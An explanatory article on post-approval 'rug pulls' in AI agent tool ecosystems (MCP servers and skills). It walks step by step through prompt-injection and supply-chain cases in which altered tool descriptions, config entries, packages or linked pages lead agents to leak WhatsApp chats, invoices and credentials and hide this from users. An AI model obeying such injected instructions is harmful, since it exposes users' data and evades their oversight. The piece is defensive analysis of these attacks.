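# Rug pulls in AI tool ecosystems: remote instructions that change after installation

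## How agents install tools and what gets checked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands and reading files or web pages. Much of what an agent can do comes from add-ons that other people wrote. A user typically approves an add-on once, at installation, and the agent keeps using it until it is removed. A rug pull is a harmful change, made after that approval, to the add-on or to something it relies on. Such a change is often easy to make because part of the text that directs the agent sits on a server whose owner can rewrite it at any time.

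Most add-ons are either Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers or skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent over MCP, an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Both have spread quickly. Developers download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that community marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of skills and that the major ones require no security review before publication.

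### An MCP tool, from connection to call

Suppose a user adds a weather server to the client, the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers: a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which sets out the parameters the tool expects. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required parameter, a city name or zip code. The client places the definition in the model's context, the text the model works from. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with "New York" filled in, and the server returns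 a line of text, which the client passes to the model.

The model is the main reader of a tool's description, even though the description looks like documentation for programmers. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, points out that the model decides whether and when to call a tool from the description alone. The description is free text that the protocol does not validate. The model also reads any descriptions of individual parameters in the input schema. If a description includes the sentence "give temperatures in Celsius for European cities", the model will normally comply, and honest tool authors routinely rely on this.

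The user approves a server when adding it, and the client may ask for approval again before individual calls. The specification recommends but does not require this second step, stating that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a call. It also recommends that clients show users what they are about to send. The software developer Simon Willison advised readers to treat these recommendations as obligations (Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*).

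The client can send `tools/list` again at any time, and the list it receives may differ from the one the user first saw. Under the specification, the set of tools "MAY change over time", and the fields listed for a tool definition don't include a version number or a hash. The list may also vary with the caller's credentials, so even a non-malicious server can send different lists to a reviewer and an ordinary user. A server that supports change notices should send one when its list changes, but only to clients that have opened a stream to receive them. The notice doesn't describe what changed, so the client has to request the whole list again to find out.

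A client's developer largely decides how often it fetches the tool list again. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the July 2026 revision describes a new freshness hint on every list, which gives the number of milliseconds the client may reuse its existing copy. In the weather example the figure is 300,000, or five minutes. The official Python kit sets the hint to zero by default, and the kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, lets clients ignore it. Fetching the list again has a legitimate purpose, since it lets every connected agent use a new feature within hours of its release. It also means that an altered description reaches the model as ordinary traffic.

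### A skill, from folder to instructions

A skill is a folder of files and needs no server of its own. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires one file, SKILL.md, and allows optional subfolders for scripts, reference documents and templates. SKILL.md opens with a header that must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Instructions follow in any format the author chooses.

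The agent loads this material in stages to save room in its context. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation works through the case of a skill for PDF files:

1. At startup the agent loads the name and description only, about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It does this for every installed skill, whether or not the user ever needs it.
2. The user asks for the text of a PDF. The model matches the request against the description and reads the body of SKILL.md, which would normally run to fewer than 5,000 tokens.
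3. The body mentions a separate guide to filling in forms. This task involves no form, so the agent leaves that file unread.

Scripts work differently. The agent runs them and receives their output, while the source code stays out of its context altogether.

A reference in SKILL.md can also point outside the folder. The instructions may direct the agent to read current guidance at a web address, and the agent then follows text that was never in the installed files. Anthropic warns that even trustworthy skills can become harmful if their external dependencies change. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted external sources of instructions.

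Whether the agent can reach such an address depends on where the skill runs. On the Claude API, Anthropic's service for developers, skills have no network access. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. On the claude.ai website, access depends on the settings. The risk from the same folder therefore differs between products.

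Approval is also coarser for a skill than for an MCP tool. According to Li and colleagues, the user consents once, at installation, and that permission holds for every later session. The permission is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its content, so it also covers later changes to the instructions, whoever makes them.

### Why outside text can steer the model

Both kinds of add-on put outside text into the model's context, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts of it are instructions. Databases had a similar weakness: if a program pastes a customer's typed name into a database command, and the "name" contains a command, the database can run it. Li and colleagues describe the fix, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's data separately so that the database never interprets the data as part of the command. A language model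 instead receives the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and any fetched web page as one stream of tokens, and has to infer from wording and position what to act on.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model carries them out with the user's permissions. The attack works because a model cannot "reliably" distinguish data from commands, as Shen and colleagues write. Willison's April 2025 claim that models trust any text that sounds convincing is too strong for current models, since developers train them to resist, and Li and colleagues report that models differ in how they behave under identical attacks. But because resistance varies with the model and the phrasing, an approval process cannot rely on the model to block every injected instruction.

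Skills make the problem harder because they consist entirely of instructions. An instruction to the model looks odd in a weather report but normal in SKILL.md. Li and colleagues argue that a reviewer would have to know what the skill is supposed to do to pick out an injected instruction, and that the short description in the header doesn't specify this well enough.

A rug pull therefore requires no malicious code. An attacker may only need to change a sentence in a tool description or on a page that a skill references.

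### What a check at installation establishes

A marketplace, client or cautious user can run several checks on a tool before accepting it. Most of these checks examine only the artifact, which is the fixed set of files or text present at installation, and each has a narrow scope.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any byte of the data changes. If a downloaded file's hash matches a recorded one, the file is identical to the one used to compute the record, though that original may itself have been unsafe. The meaning of a match also depends on who keeps the record. specification.website's *Agent Skills Discovery* describes a draft convention under which publishers list their skills in an index on their own site, with a hash beside each download address. A match with that index shows that the file is the one the publisher currently lists. To check that it is also the file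 a reviewer read last month, the user must have kept last month's hash. Accepting only that one recorded version or hash is called pinning.

A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. The signature is evidence of the file's origin but not of the publisher's intent. Signatures are optional for agent tools. Shen and colleagues note that MCP requires neither cryptographic server identity nor content integrity, so in practice users trust a web address or a location on disk. According to Li and colleagues, no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity.

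Static analysis examines files without running them. A scanner looks for patterns that its makers associate with harm, such as a script that reads password files and opens a network connection. A clean result means that the scanner found none of these patterns. Some scanners also flag links. In a May 2026 audit on the skills directory skills.sh, the security company Snyk rated a skill that fetches web pages as medium risk, in part because of an "unverifiable external dependency" (skills.sh's *fetch* (2026)). The warning is fair, but a scan of the files cannot show what the remote page will contain next week.

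Other checks cover less than their names suggest. The standard's own validation tool checks that a skill's header is well formed and its name follows the rules. Anthropic offers enterprise customers content scanning for skills uploaded through claude.ai and Cowork, but customers have to turn it on, and it doesn't cover skills uploaded through the API. Everyone else has to read the files themselves. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* advises users to read the bundled files of any skill from a less trusted source and watch for instructions that connect the agent to untrusted outside addresses.

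For MCP, how much these checks can cover depends on where the server runs, as Totten (2026) explains in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, written for Zuplo, a company that sells a gateway for MCP traffic. A local server is code on the user's machine, so the user can read it, pin a version, and compare old and new at each upgrade. With a remote server, the user has no program to hash and can check only the latest response to `tools/list`, which the operator can change at any time. A pinned local program can still download text when it starts, so Totten's claim that a local server's definitions change only when the user changes them holds only for self-contained programs. Li and colleagues describe a similar gap in skills whose scripts name a software package without fixing its version, so the script uses the publisher's latest release.

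The balance has been shifting toward remote servers. In April 2025, Willison wrote that MCP servers were usually programs on the user's own computer. The main change in the protocol's July 2026 revision lets any copy of a server answer any request, which mostly helps companies that run large remote services.

### The name, and who can make the change

Holloway's *Who pulled the first rug?* found the earliest recorded use of "to pull the rug from under someone" in an Iowa newspaper of 1928. The phrase's sense as a type of fraud comes from cryptocurrency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two California Men Charged in Largest NFT Scheme Prosecuted to Date* describes a rug pull as a scheme whose creator solicits funds for a digital-asset project and then abruptly abandons it. By April 2025, Elena Cross had applied the term to MCP tools whose definitions change after installation, in an essay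 that Willison quotes. In both cases, people commit themselves because the start looks honest, and the harm comes later. The parallel is loose, though, because investors eventually notice that a founder has vanished with their money, while an altered tool can keep doing its advertised job, so its users may not notice the change.

In the cryptocurrency cases the project's creator is the culprit, but with agent tools it may also be an outsider. The original author may have planned the change from the start and waited for enough installations to make it worthwhile. An outsider may take over the author's account, steal the credentials that allow publication, or claim a name or repository that the author has abandoned. An outsider can also register an expired web domain, and every installed copy that still points to the old address will then fetch whatever the new owner puts there. The *Agent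 Skills Threat Model* from SafeDep, a software supply-chain security company, groups account takeover and abandoned repositories together as repository hijacking. Li and colleagues explain that hijacking is attractive because the harmful version arrives as a routine update from a source users already trust, so the hijacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install it.

Someone with no connection to a tool's author may also control a package the tool installs or a page it reads. The security company PromptArmor warns in *50 percent of skills include external packages and URLs* that these third parties can change what a package or address returns after a user has approved the skill. Even a thorough background check on the author would not cover them.

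## Approved MCP tools that changed later

Users know an approved MCP server mainly by its name, which can stay the same while other things change: the tool definitions the server sends, the command the client has saved for starting it, the package that holds its code, and any further packages that the code downloads when it runs. Researchers have documented a case of each. In these cases, pinning helped, or would have helped, only where it covered the part that changed.

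### The definitions a server sends

The best-documented demonstration of a changed definition is Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which the AI security company published in April of that year. The researchers connected an agent, running in a client such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server through which the agent could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a single tool that returned a random fact of the day. The attack then went as follows:

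1. When the attacker's server first started, it sent a harmless one-line description of the fact tool, and the user approved it.
2. When the server started a second time, it sent a different description under the same tool name. The new text had nothing to do with facts. It instructed the model to redirect any outgoing WhatsApp message to another phone number and to include the user's earlier messages.
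3. The client passed the new description to the model and didn't notify the user of the change.
4. The user asked the agent to send an ordinary message. The model followed the altered description and called the trusted server's sending tool with the new number and the chat history filled in.
5. The client asked the user to confirm the call. The dialog showed a bare phone number and what looked like a short greeting, because the rest of the message lay outside the visible part of the box.

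The model never had to call the fact tool. It reads the definitions from all connected servers together, so a description from one server can affect how it uses another. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the trusted server sent the messages, with permissions the user had given it. The attacker could also serve the altered description for only a short time, or only to certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

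In a second experiment, the researchers put similar instructions in a WhatsApp message to the user instead of using the attacker's server. The agent leaked the user's contacts, but only after the researchers reworked the text, and they found this attack somewhat harder. They suggest that training may lead models to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, an attacker gains more from controlling a tool's description than its output.

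In the first experiment, only the tool's description changed. The tool's name and the server's program stayed the same. The program contained both descriptions from the start, so pinning it would not have detected the change, although someone who read the source code could have found the second description. A client that had pinned the approved definition could have caught the change at the second start and withheld the new text from the model. Schemes for signed definitions build on the same idea.

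On June 30, Microsoft (2026) published a scenario in which the attack takes place in a company's finance department. A team builds an agent to help analysts handle supplier invoices and connects it to three tools: the company's list of approved suppliers, its email, and an outside MCP server that checks bank details against a reference database. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server for production use, and nobody does a separate security review.

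A developer then pushes an update to the outside server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but the description now contains an instruction, presented as part of a fraud check, to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next call. If the company's settings don't require reapproval when a description changes, the new text takes effect at once. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary along with the bank details. The server returns a plausible "validated" result and passes the summary to the attacker. The agent has permission for every step, so default settings may produce no alert.

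Here too, pinning the definition would expose the update, but a list of approved servers would not, because the server is still on it. Unlike in the WhatsApp attack, the agent sends the data to the attacker's own server as an extra value in an expected call, so a control that inspects the contents of outgoing calls might stop it.

Microsoft writes that the scenario reflects techniques "observed in 2026" against a growing range of enterprise agents. It names no affected organisation and says it doesn't disclose such details. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, describes the invoice example as an illustration of the pattern rather than a report about a named victim. Microsoft's post is therefore good evidence of how the attack would work in an ordinary office, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone has carried it out.

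A live example followed six weeks later. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described a campaign that Pillar Security, another AI security company, had found on GitHub. The attacker ran a remote MCP server named productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Both worked normally at first. After a client's third tool call, the server changed its replies to that client's later `tools/list` requests. The new definitions contained instructions for the agent to search the user's computer for passwords and access keys, including those for Amazon's cloud service, and to hide the search from the user. A reviewer who tried a tool only once or twice would have received only the harmless definitions.

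The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. One GitHub account submitted 23 of them to unrelated projects within 74 minutes on August 10, 2026. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two were submissions to directories or lists. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and maintainers had merged none through GitHub's usual mechanism. Fogel names no victim, but Pillar connected to the server with harmless requests and confirmed that it was online and sending the altered instructions.

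As in the WhatsApp demonstration, the harmful text was in the server's source code from the beginning, and here the source was public. Only the text that connected clients received changed. A client that pinned the tool definitions would have caught this if it compared them every time it fetched the list, but not if it compared them only at installation. After the third call, the server also changed its prompts, which are ready-made instructions that a client fetches with a `prompts/get` request. To detect that change, the client would have needed to pin the prompts too.

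### The client's record of what the user approved

A client keeps a configuration entry for each local server, with the server's name, the command that starts it, and any arguments. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, these entries can sit in a file inside the project. If a team shares the project through a repository, it shares the entries too, so one developer can set up a server for everyone.

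Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP entry to the entry's name alone. The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The researchers first added an entry with a harmless command, which a user approved when opening the project. They then kept the name but changed the command to one that gave them remote control of the user's machine. Cursor ran the new command each time the user opened the project, without asking for approval again.

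To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed permission to change the shared repository or some other way to write files on the victim's computer, according to the advisory text reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136*. A malicious colleague could have that access, as could someone who had stolen a colleague's account. Developers' machines are attractive targets because they often hold credentials for a company's cloud services. The security company Tenable reports that nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure, so the known case is a demonstration.

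Check Point reported the problem on July 16, 2025, to Cursor's developers, who released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that Cursor now asks for approval after any change to an entry, even an added space. The attack changed the command but left the name and the user's earlier approval in place, so comparing the full entry was enough to catch it.

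That comparison covers only the text of the entry. Many entries start a script or package stored elsewhere, and whoever controls that code can change what runs without changing the entry. In the demonstration, the altered entry started a separate script that contained the harmful code. If the user had approved an entry pointing to a harmless version of that script, the comparison would not have detected a later change to the script.

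Some pages use the CVE number, or Check Point's nickname "MCPoison", for a different attack. The security firm Zealynx describes the flaw as one in which an attacker's server puts instructions in tool descriptions for the model to read. In the attack Check Point reported, Cursor ran the changed command directly, and the model didn't have to read or obey anything. CVE-2025-54136 refers only to this flaw in Cursor versions before 1.3, not to rug pulls in general. Updating Cursor would not stop the WhatsApp attack, because the configuration entry never changed in that attack. Whether other clients ask for approval again after a change has to be checked for each client. The flaw is also separate from CVE-2025-54135, or "CurXecute", which a different group of researchers found in Cursor and disclosed four days earlier.

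### The package that contains the server

Many local MCP servers come from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In September 2025 an attacker used npm to publish a server that stole email. Koi, the security company that found the theft, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in the wild.

The server, postmark-mcp, let an agent send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark had an official server of that name on GitHub but says it had not published it on npm. An unaffiliated developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name. Koi counted fifteen versions that worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email the server sent. Recipients still got their messages and couldn't see the extra address, and the agent received the normal report of success.

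The developer first uploaded postmark-mcp on September 15 and released the harmful version on September 17, according to The Hacker News (2025). A timeline from the security company Snyk matches this, showing a rapid series of versions over those two days. This clean period is much shorter than some accounts suggest. Koi, for example, describes a package that had become part of developers' daily work and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns harmful. Two days leave little time to earn a reputation, so the borrowed name and code probably did more to win users' trust than the fifteen clean versions. Because the period was so short, many users may have installed the harmful version from the start. For them postmark-mcp was a fake package, and only users who updated from an earlier version suffered a rug pull.

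The scale of the theft is uncertain. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, including those of the clean versions. The larger figures in circulation come from a calculation that Koi labels a "guestimate". Koi starts from 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20 per cent are in active use, and treats each of those as one organisation, which gives 300. It then assumes that each organisation sends 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Only the downloads were counted, and they are a poor measure of users because one team may download a package many times. Koi's calculation gives a rough idea of the possible exposure but doesn't establish the number of victims.

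The developer deleted the package from npm by September 25, after Koi contacted him. This stopped new installations but left existing copies running, so users had to find and remove the server themselves. On September 26, OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, added the entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which lists 1.0.16 as the first harmful version. Scanners that checked the database could recognise the package from then on, nine days after the harmful release.

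Pinning the package version would have protected anyone who had accepted a clean release, but it would have kept a user who first installed and pinned version 1.0.16 on the altered code. Pinning the tool definitions would have missed the change in either case, because the added line was in the code that sends the email and the definition the model read hadn't changed. Catching this kind of change calls for testing what the tool does.

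PointGuard AI's *Poisoned MCP Tool Descriptions Turn Trust into Risk*, an assessment of Microsoft's scenario, finds no confirmed exploitation outside demonstrations, and PolicyLayer classes the WhatsApp attack as research, not a compromise of real users. Both are discussing changed tool definitions. Malicious package updates, such as postmark-mcp's, had already reached users by then, and Fogel notes that Koi later documented a second case, a working MCP command tool that an update turned into a backdoor. The Deadbugz server is evidence that an attacker has also tried changing tool definitions against the public, though nobody has publicly identified a victim.

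### A dependency chosen when the tool runs

Li and colleagues describe skill scripts that name a package without specifying a version. An MCP server can have the same gap even if its own package is pinned. SafeDep worked through an example with a skill.

The skill in the example formats source code by having the agent run a short Python script with uv, a program that runs Python scripts and installs the packages they need. A comment at the top of the script lists one required package, halo4, without a version number. When the agent runs the script, uv installs the latest version of halo4 from the public Python registry in a temporary environment and runs the script with it. At the time of review, halo4 and everything in the skill's folder are harmless. But the attacker, who controls halo4, can publish a harmful version weeks later. The next time the agent formats a file, that version runs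 with all the agent's permissions.

SafeDep's example demonstrates the mechanism, but SafeDep ran no malicious code and reports no attack of this kind. The mechanism doesn't depend on a bug in uv, because the Python standard for these comments recommends fixed versions but leaves them optional, so a malicious author can omit them.

In this example, the instructions, the script and the package's name stay the same while the package's code changes, so a hash of the skill's folder would still match on the day of the attack. A pin would work only if it fixed the versions of halo4 and any packages it downloads. Since the skill's author writes the list of dependencies, a user who wants this protection has to add the version numbers or refuse skills that lack them.

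In MCP, the same problem usually arises through npx, a command that can download a package from npm and run it in one step. If a configuration entry names a server's package without a version, npx chooses the version when the client starts the server, so the entry's text, which Cursor now checks, stays the same from one release to the next.

Companies also have difficulty keeping track of such servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on Glow Labs' study of transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an outdated MCP server. A server run through npx doesn't appear in a project's dependency file, so scanners that read those files miss it. Security software on the developer's computer records a routine event, a trusted program installing a public package.

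The same research shows that an old, pinned version is not necessarily safe. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in a set of example servers that their maintainers stopped working on in May 2025. One flaw, in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser, allows an attacker to run any command on the machine through prompt injection. The maintainers replied that no fix would come from their repository. Glow Labs has still counted more than 17.3 million downloads of outdated packages since July 2025, and in 98 per cent of the sessions it studied, the agent appears to have supplied the package name from its training data. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use these flaws. But pinning one of these servers would preserve its flaw, so users who pin a version also have to keep checking whether anyone has found a problem in it.

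## Skills whose instructions sit behind a link

A web page that a skill tells the agent to read can change even when the skill's files and packages are pinned. In June 2026, the security startup AIR published an experiment in which such a page led agents to run a script, although the skill itself contained no malicious lines.

### AIR's landing-page skill

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and from the traces it left on GitHub. AIR's researchers, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, say they needed less than an hour to prepare it. Their skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and then build a landing page, a single web page that promotes a product. It used Stitch, a genuine Google design tool, to generate the designs. The Hacker News describes how AIR spread the skill and then turned it:

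1. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The repository accepted the skill after a few days, and the skill then appeared with the whole repository's star count.
2. AIR tested the skill against several scanners, including those of Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh, and all of them marked it safe. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software development kit (SDK), the code through which other programs use Stitch, by following documentation at an outside address. AIR owned that address, but at this stage it led to Google's real documentation.
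3. AIR ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who installed the skill and used it.
4. Once the skill had spread widely, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page told the agent to download and run a script.
5. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached.

An attacker could have used the same access to read files or enter a company's internal systems, as far as the agent's permissions allowed. The swap did not change the skill's files, so a hash recorded at approval would still have matched, and scanners that read only those files could not have detected the swap.

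At least one scanner detected the skill's external downloads. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit shown on skills.sh, describes them as dependencies that the design work requires and rates the skill safe. The audit is dated May 2, the day skills.sh first recorded the skill. If the link still led to Google's documentation that day, the explanation was reasonable, but it applied only to the page as it was then.

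### What gave the page its authority

The skill's instructions directed the agent to AIR's page and specified how much weight to give what it found there. Hoppe reproduces these instructions, which come at the start of SKILL.md in a setup phase that the agent must finish before it interviews the user.

The skill's instructions first tell the agent to consult the SDK's documentation and treat it as the "ground truth", because the SDK is new and still changing. This is sensible advice in an honest skill, since a model's training data may predate the current version. It also directs the agent to trust the page over what the model already knows whenever the two conflict.

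The skill then tells the agent to install the SDK if it is missing, usually for the whole computer rather than one project. An installation command on the page so looks like part of a task the agent is already doing. A model trained to resist instructions in web pages has little reason to resist this one, because the skill the user installed told it to expect installation steps there.

Other instructions keep the user out of the process by having the agent handle the technicalities itself. If the connection fails, the agent is supposed to diagnose the problem and retry once before involving the user. Most people who want a landing page would welcome this, but it also removes a point at which they might have asked why a design tool needed to run an unfamiliar script. Hoppe counts the skill's rule against displaying the user's access key as another way of suppressing output, but that rule covers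 only the key.

The addresses appear at the bottom of the file, far from the setup steps, in a list of documentation links. AIR's domain contained the word "stitch", while Google hosts the real tool on its own domain. Hoppe points out that everything else in the file could be the same in a harmless skill, so the only clue was who owned that one address.

A reviewer can detect an impostor by starting from Google's own site and checking whether it links to the same documentation. Hoppe therefore goes too far in concluding that anyone who doesn't know Google's address by heart has no chance of noticing. But this check would have found nothing wrong if an attacker had taken over the genuine documentation site, because the address would have been correct.

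AIR concluded more broadly that a skill's effective content includes the web resources it refers to as well as its files, according to Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control*. Ory has an interest in this argument because it sells software that controls what agents may do, but the experiment supports the conclusion, since the instruction that mattered was never in the folder the user approved.

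Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes skills from February 2026 that already kept their malicious logic entirely outside SKILL.md, which got them past the limited static analysis of ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. One variant had nearly 100 installations when Snyk wrote about it. AIR's experiment added a delay, so even someone who followed the link during the review would have seen Google's documentation.

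### The figure of 26,000 agents

AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and The Hacker News notes that AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace, which it pitched at the end of its own report. By September the company had raised $50 million and was offering a firewall that evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026).

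The marketplace's own listing, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 27,500 installs, which is some outside evidence that the skill spread. That number is close to AIR's, but the listing counts installations, including any by people who never used the skill, while AIR says it counted agents that ran the script. The listing may also miss people who copied the skill straight from GitHub. It makes it plausible that AIR reached a large audience, but doesn't show how many agents followed the changed page's instructions.

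AIR also claims that it could have taken full control of every agent it reached, but that would have depended on each agent's settings. Skills on the Claude API have no network access, so an agent there could not have fetched the page. AIR would have demonstrated the mechanism equally well with far fewer agents.

### A campaign that changed the skill files

Less than three weeks after AIR's report, an attacker carried out a real rug pull on skills.sh by changing the skills themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to the GitHub account karli-paperclip, which impersonated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

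On July 2, 2026, the attacker registered a look-alike domain, created a GitHub organisation with a name close to Paperclip's, and copied the project's whole repository into it, including its set of useful skills. By July 5, the copied skills were listed on skills.sh. Their files were still identical to the originals, and one skill already showed 2,264 installs. The next day, the attacker added malicious code to the Paperclip server program in the same repository but did not change the skill documents.

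The skills turned malicious on July 11, when the attacker put the same altered installation guide in seven places in the repository. The guide instructed agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched the computer for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and code repositories, and sent them to the attacker. The guide also directed agents to install the attacker's copy of Paperclip instead of the legitimate package, describing the copy as the only supported way to install the software. This claim of authority, which made the legitimate package look like the wrong choice, was similar to the instruction in AIR's skill to trust the documentation over the agent's own knowledge.

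A reviewer who read only the SKILL.md of the skill they wanted could easily have missed the change, because the main skill files still described ordinary tasks and contained no harmful command. They told the agent to open the installation guide only if Paperclip was missing or needed to be started. Well-designed skills defer instructions this way to save room in the model's context. Several skills also referred the agent to another skill in the set, which pointed to the guide.

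A hash would have exposed this change, though not AIR's. Anyone who hashed a complete skill folder on July 5 and again after July 11 would have found a mismatch. A hash of SKILL.md alone could have missed the altered guide, which was a secondary file. As with postmark-mcp, the check would have helped only people who started from a clean version. The malicious guide also linked to a program that the attacker could replace without changing the guide's hash.

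The same attacker had much less success on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Defenders spotted a package with a similar credential stealer less than two hours after it was published there on July 13, and found a second, published on July 20, within an hour. The altered skills stayed on skills.sh from July 11 until August 2, and were on its trending list on July 11 and again later that month. This is only one campaign, but it allows a direct comparison of how quickly two ecosystems detected the same attacker. Researchers and automated tools have watched package registries for years, while skill marketplaces are new.

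### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By August 2, the Paperclip skills together showed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity says it doesn't know how many people this represents. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, counts installations rather than users, so one person who installs a skill on three machines can add three to the count.

Zenity then added up the install counters of all the skills in the family, which multiplies the effect. The skills shared a repository and referred to one another, so many people may have installed several. Individual skills repeatedly showed close to 300,000 installs, and six such counters would add up to about 1.8 million. If everyone had installed the whole set, about 300,000 installations of the set could account for nearly the entire total. Zenity hasn't established that this happened, but the total could be far higher than the number of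 users.

The total also includes installs from before July 11, when the skill files were still clean. After that date, an installed skill could do harm through the guide only if the agent opened it. An agent working with a Paperclip system that was already running might never have opened the guide, although other parts of the attacker's software had their own triggers.

Install counts may be unreliable. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) summarises research by the security company Orca Security, which found that anyone could inflate them on a prominent skills marketplace by sending simple web requests, without logging in. Zenity doesn't accuse this attacker of inflating the figures, but an attacker who wants a place on a trending list has a reason to do it. A high count is therefore weak evidence of a skill's safety and of the damage it caused.

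### Copies that outlive the original

Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. This stopped new installations from those sources, but it did not remove existing copies, because installing a skill usually means downloading it from GitHub and storing it locally, according to Orca Security. Zenity warns that copies may also remain in other people's repositories and on sites that collect skills from many places. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* says that anyone who installed one has to remove it by hand, and notes that Zenity sells agent security and offers a free tool for testing skills.

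The stored copies still contain instructions for the agent to contact the attacker's server. The attacker can't steal anything through them while the server is offline or a company's network blocks it. This is one reason Zenity tells defenders to block the domain as well as search for the files. On July 30 the attacker moved part of the operation to a second address, so blocking only the exact first address would not have been enough.

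The harmful text of a skill like AIR's exists in one place, so once the skill is exposed, restoring or deleting the page disarms every copy at once, including copies that nobody knows about. But every copy also keeps the link. Hoppe found AIR's skill still in the public repository on September 23, three months after AIR had explained what it was. Everyone who has the skill now depends on AIR to keep the domain and leave the page harmless. If AIR lets the registration lapse, they will depend on whoever registers the domain next.

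### Links that change owner

Researchers showed in March 2026 that an outsider can take over a skill's source without stealing a password. According to CraftedSignal (2026), a security brief, when a GitHub user renames an account, the old name becomes available. Someone else can then claim it, recreate the repository at its old address and serve any content to people who follow the old link. The researchers found seven repositories open to this takeover, with 121 skills pointing to them. The most popular of these skills had more than 2,000 downloads.

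This is a small number next to the 238,180 unique skills in the research. But the skills averaged about 17 per repository, so claiming one abandoned name could redirect many listings. After a takeover, a copy already downloaded keeps its old text until the user updates it, while a new user receives the harmful version from the start, under a listing whose reputation came from the previous owner's work.

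AIR later reported the same weakness on a larger scale in a study it called SkillJacking. According to *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's September 2026 report on a different flaw, the company took over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. *Partnering with Air*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, gives a somewhat different account, in which AIR registered dead links that the skills were pulling their dependencies and prompts from.

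The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, since a dead link can lead to an abandoned repository, but they suggest different consequences. If the repository supplies the skill's own files, a new owner reaches people who install or update the skill. If the installed skill loads a prompt from the link whenever it runs, the new owner reaches every existing copy immediately, without an update. The second case is much closer to AIR's June experiment, except that the skill's original author may be honest.

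The 134,000 figure warrants the same caution as the 26,000. Sequoia writes that AIR took control of the agents that "had installed" the skills, which suggests a count based on installs. AIR says in its summary only that the takeover affected them. In June, by contrast, AIR counted messages that a script sent back. Without evidence that each of the 134,000 agents contacted AIR, the figure is better read as a count of agents exposed to the takeover than of agents AIR controlled. It averages about 145 agents per skill, so most of the skills were probably little known, with few people watching them.

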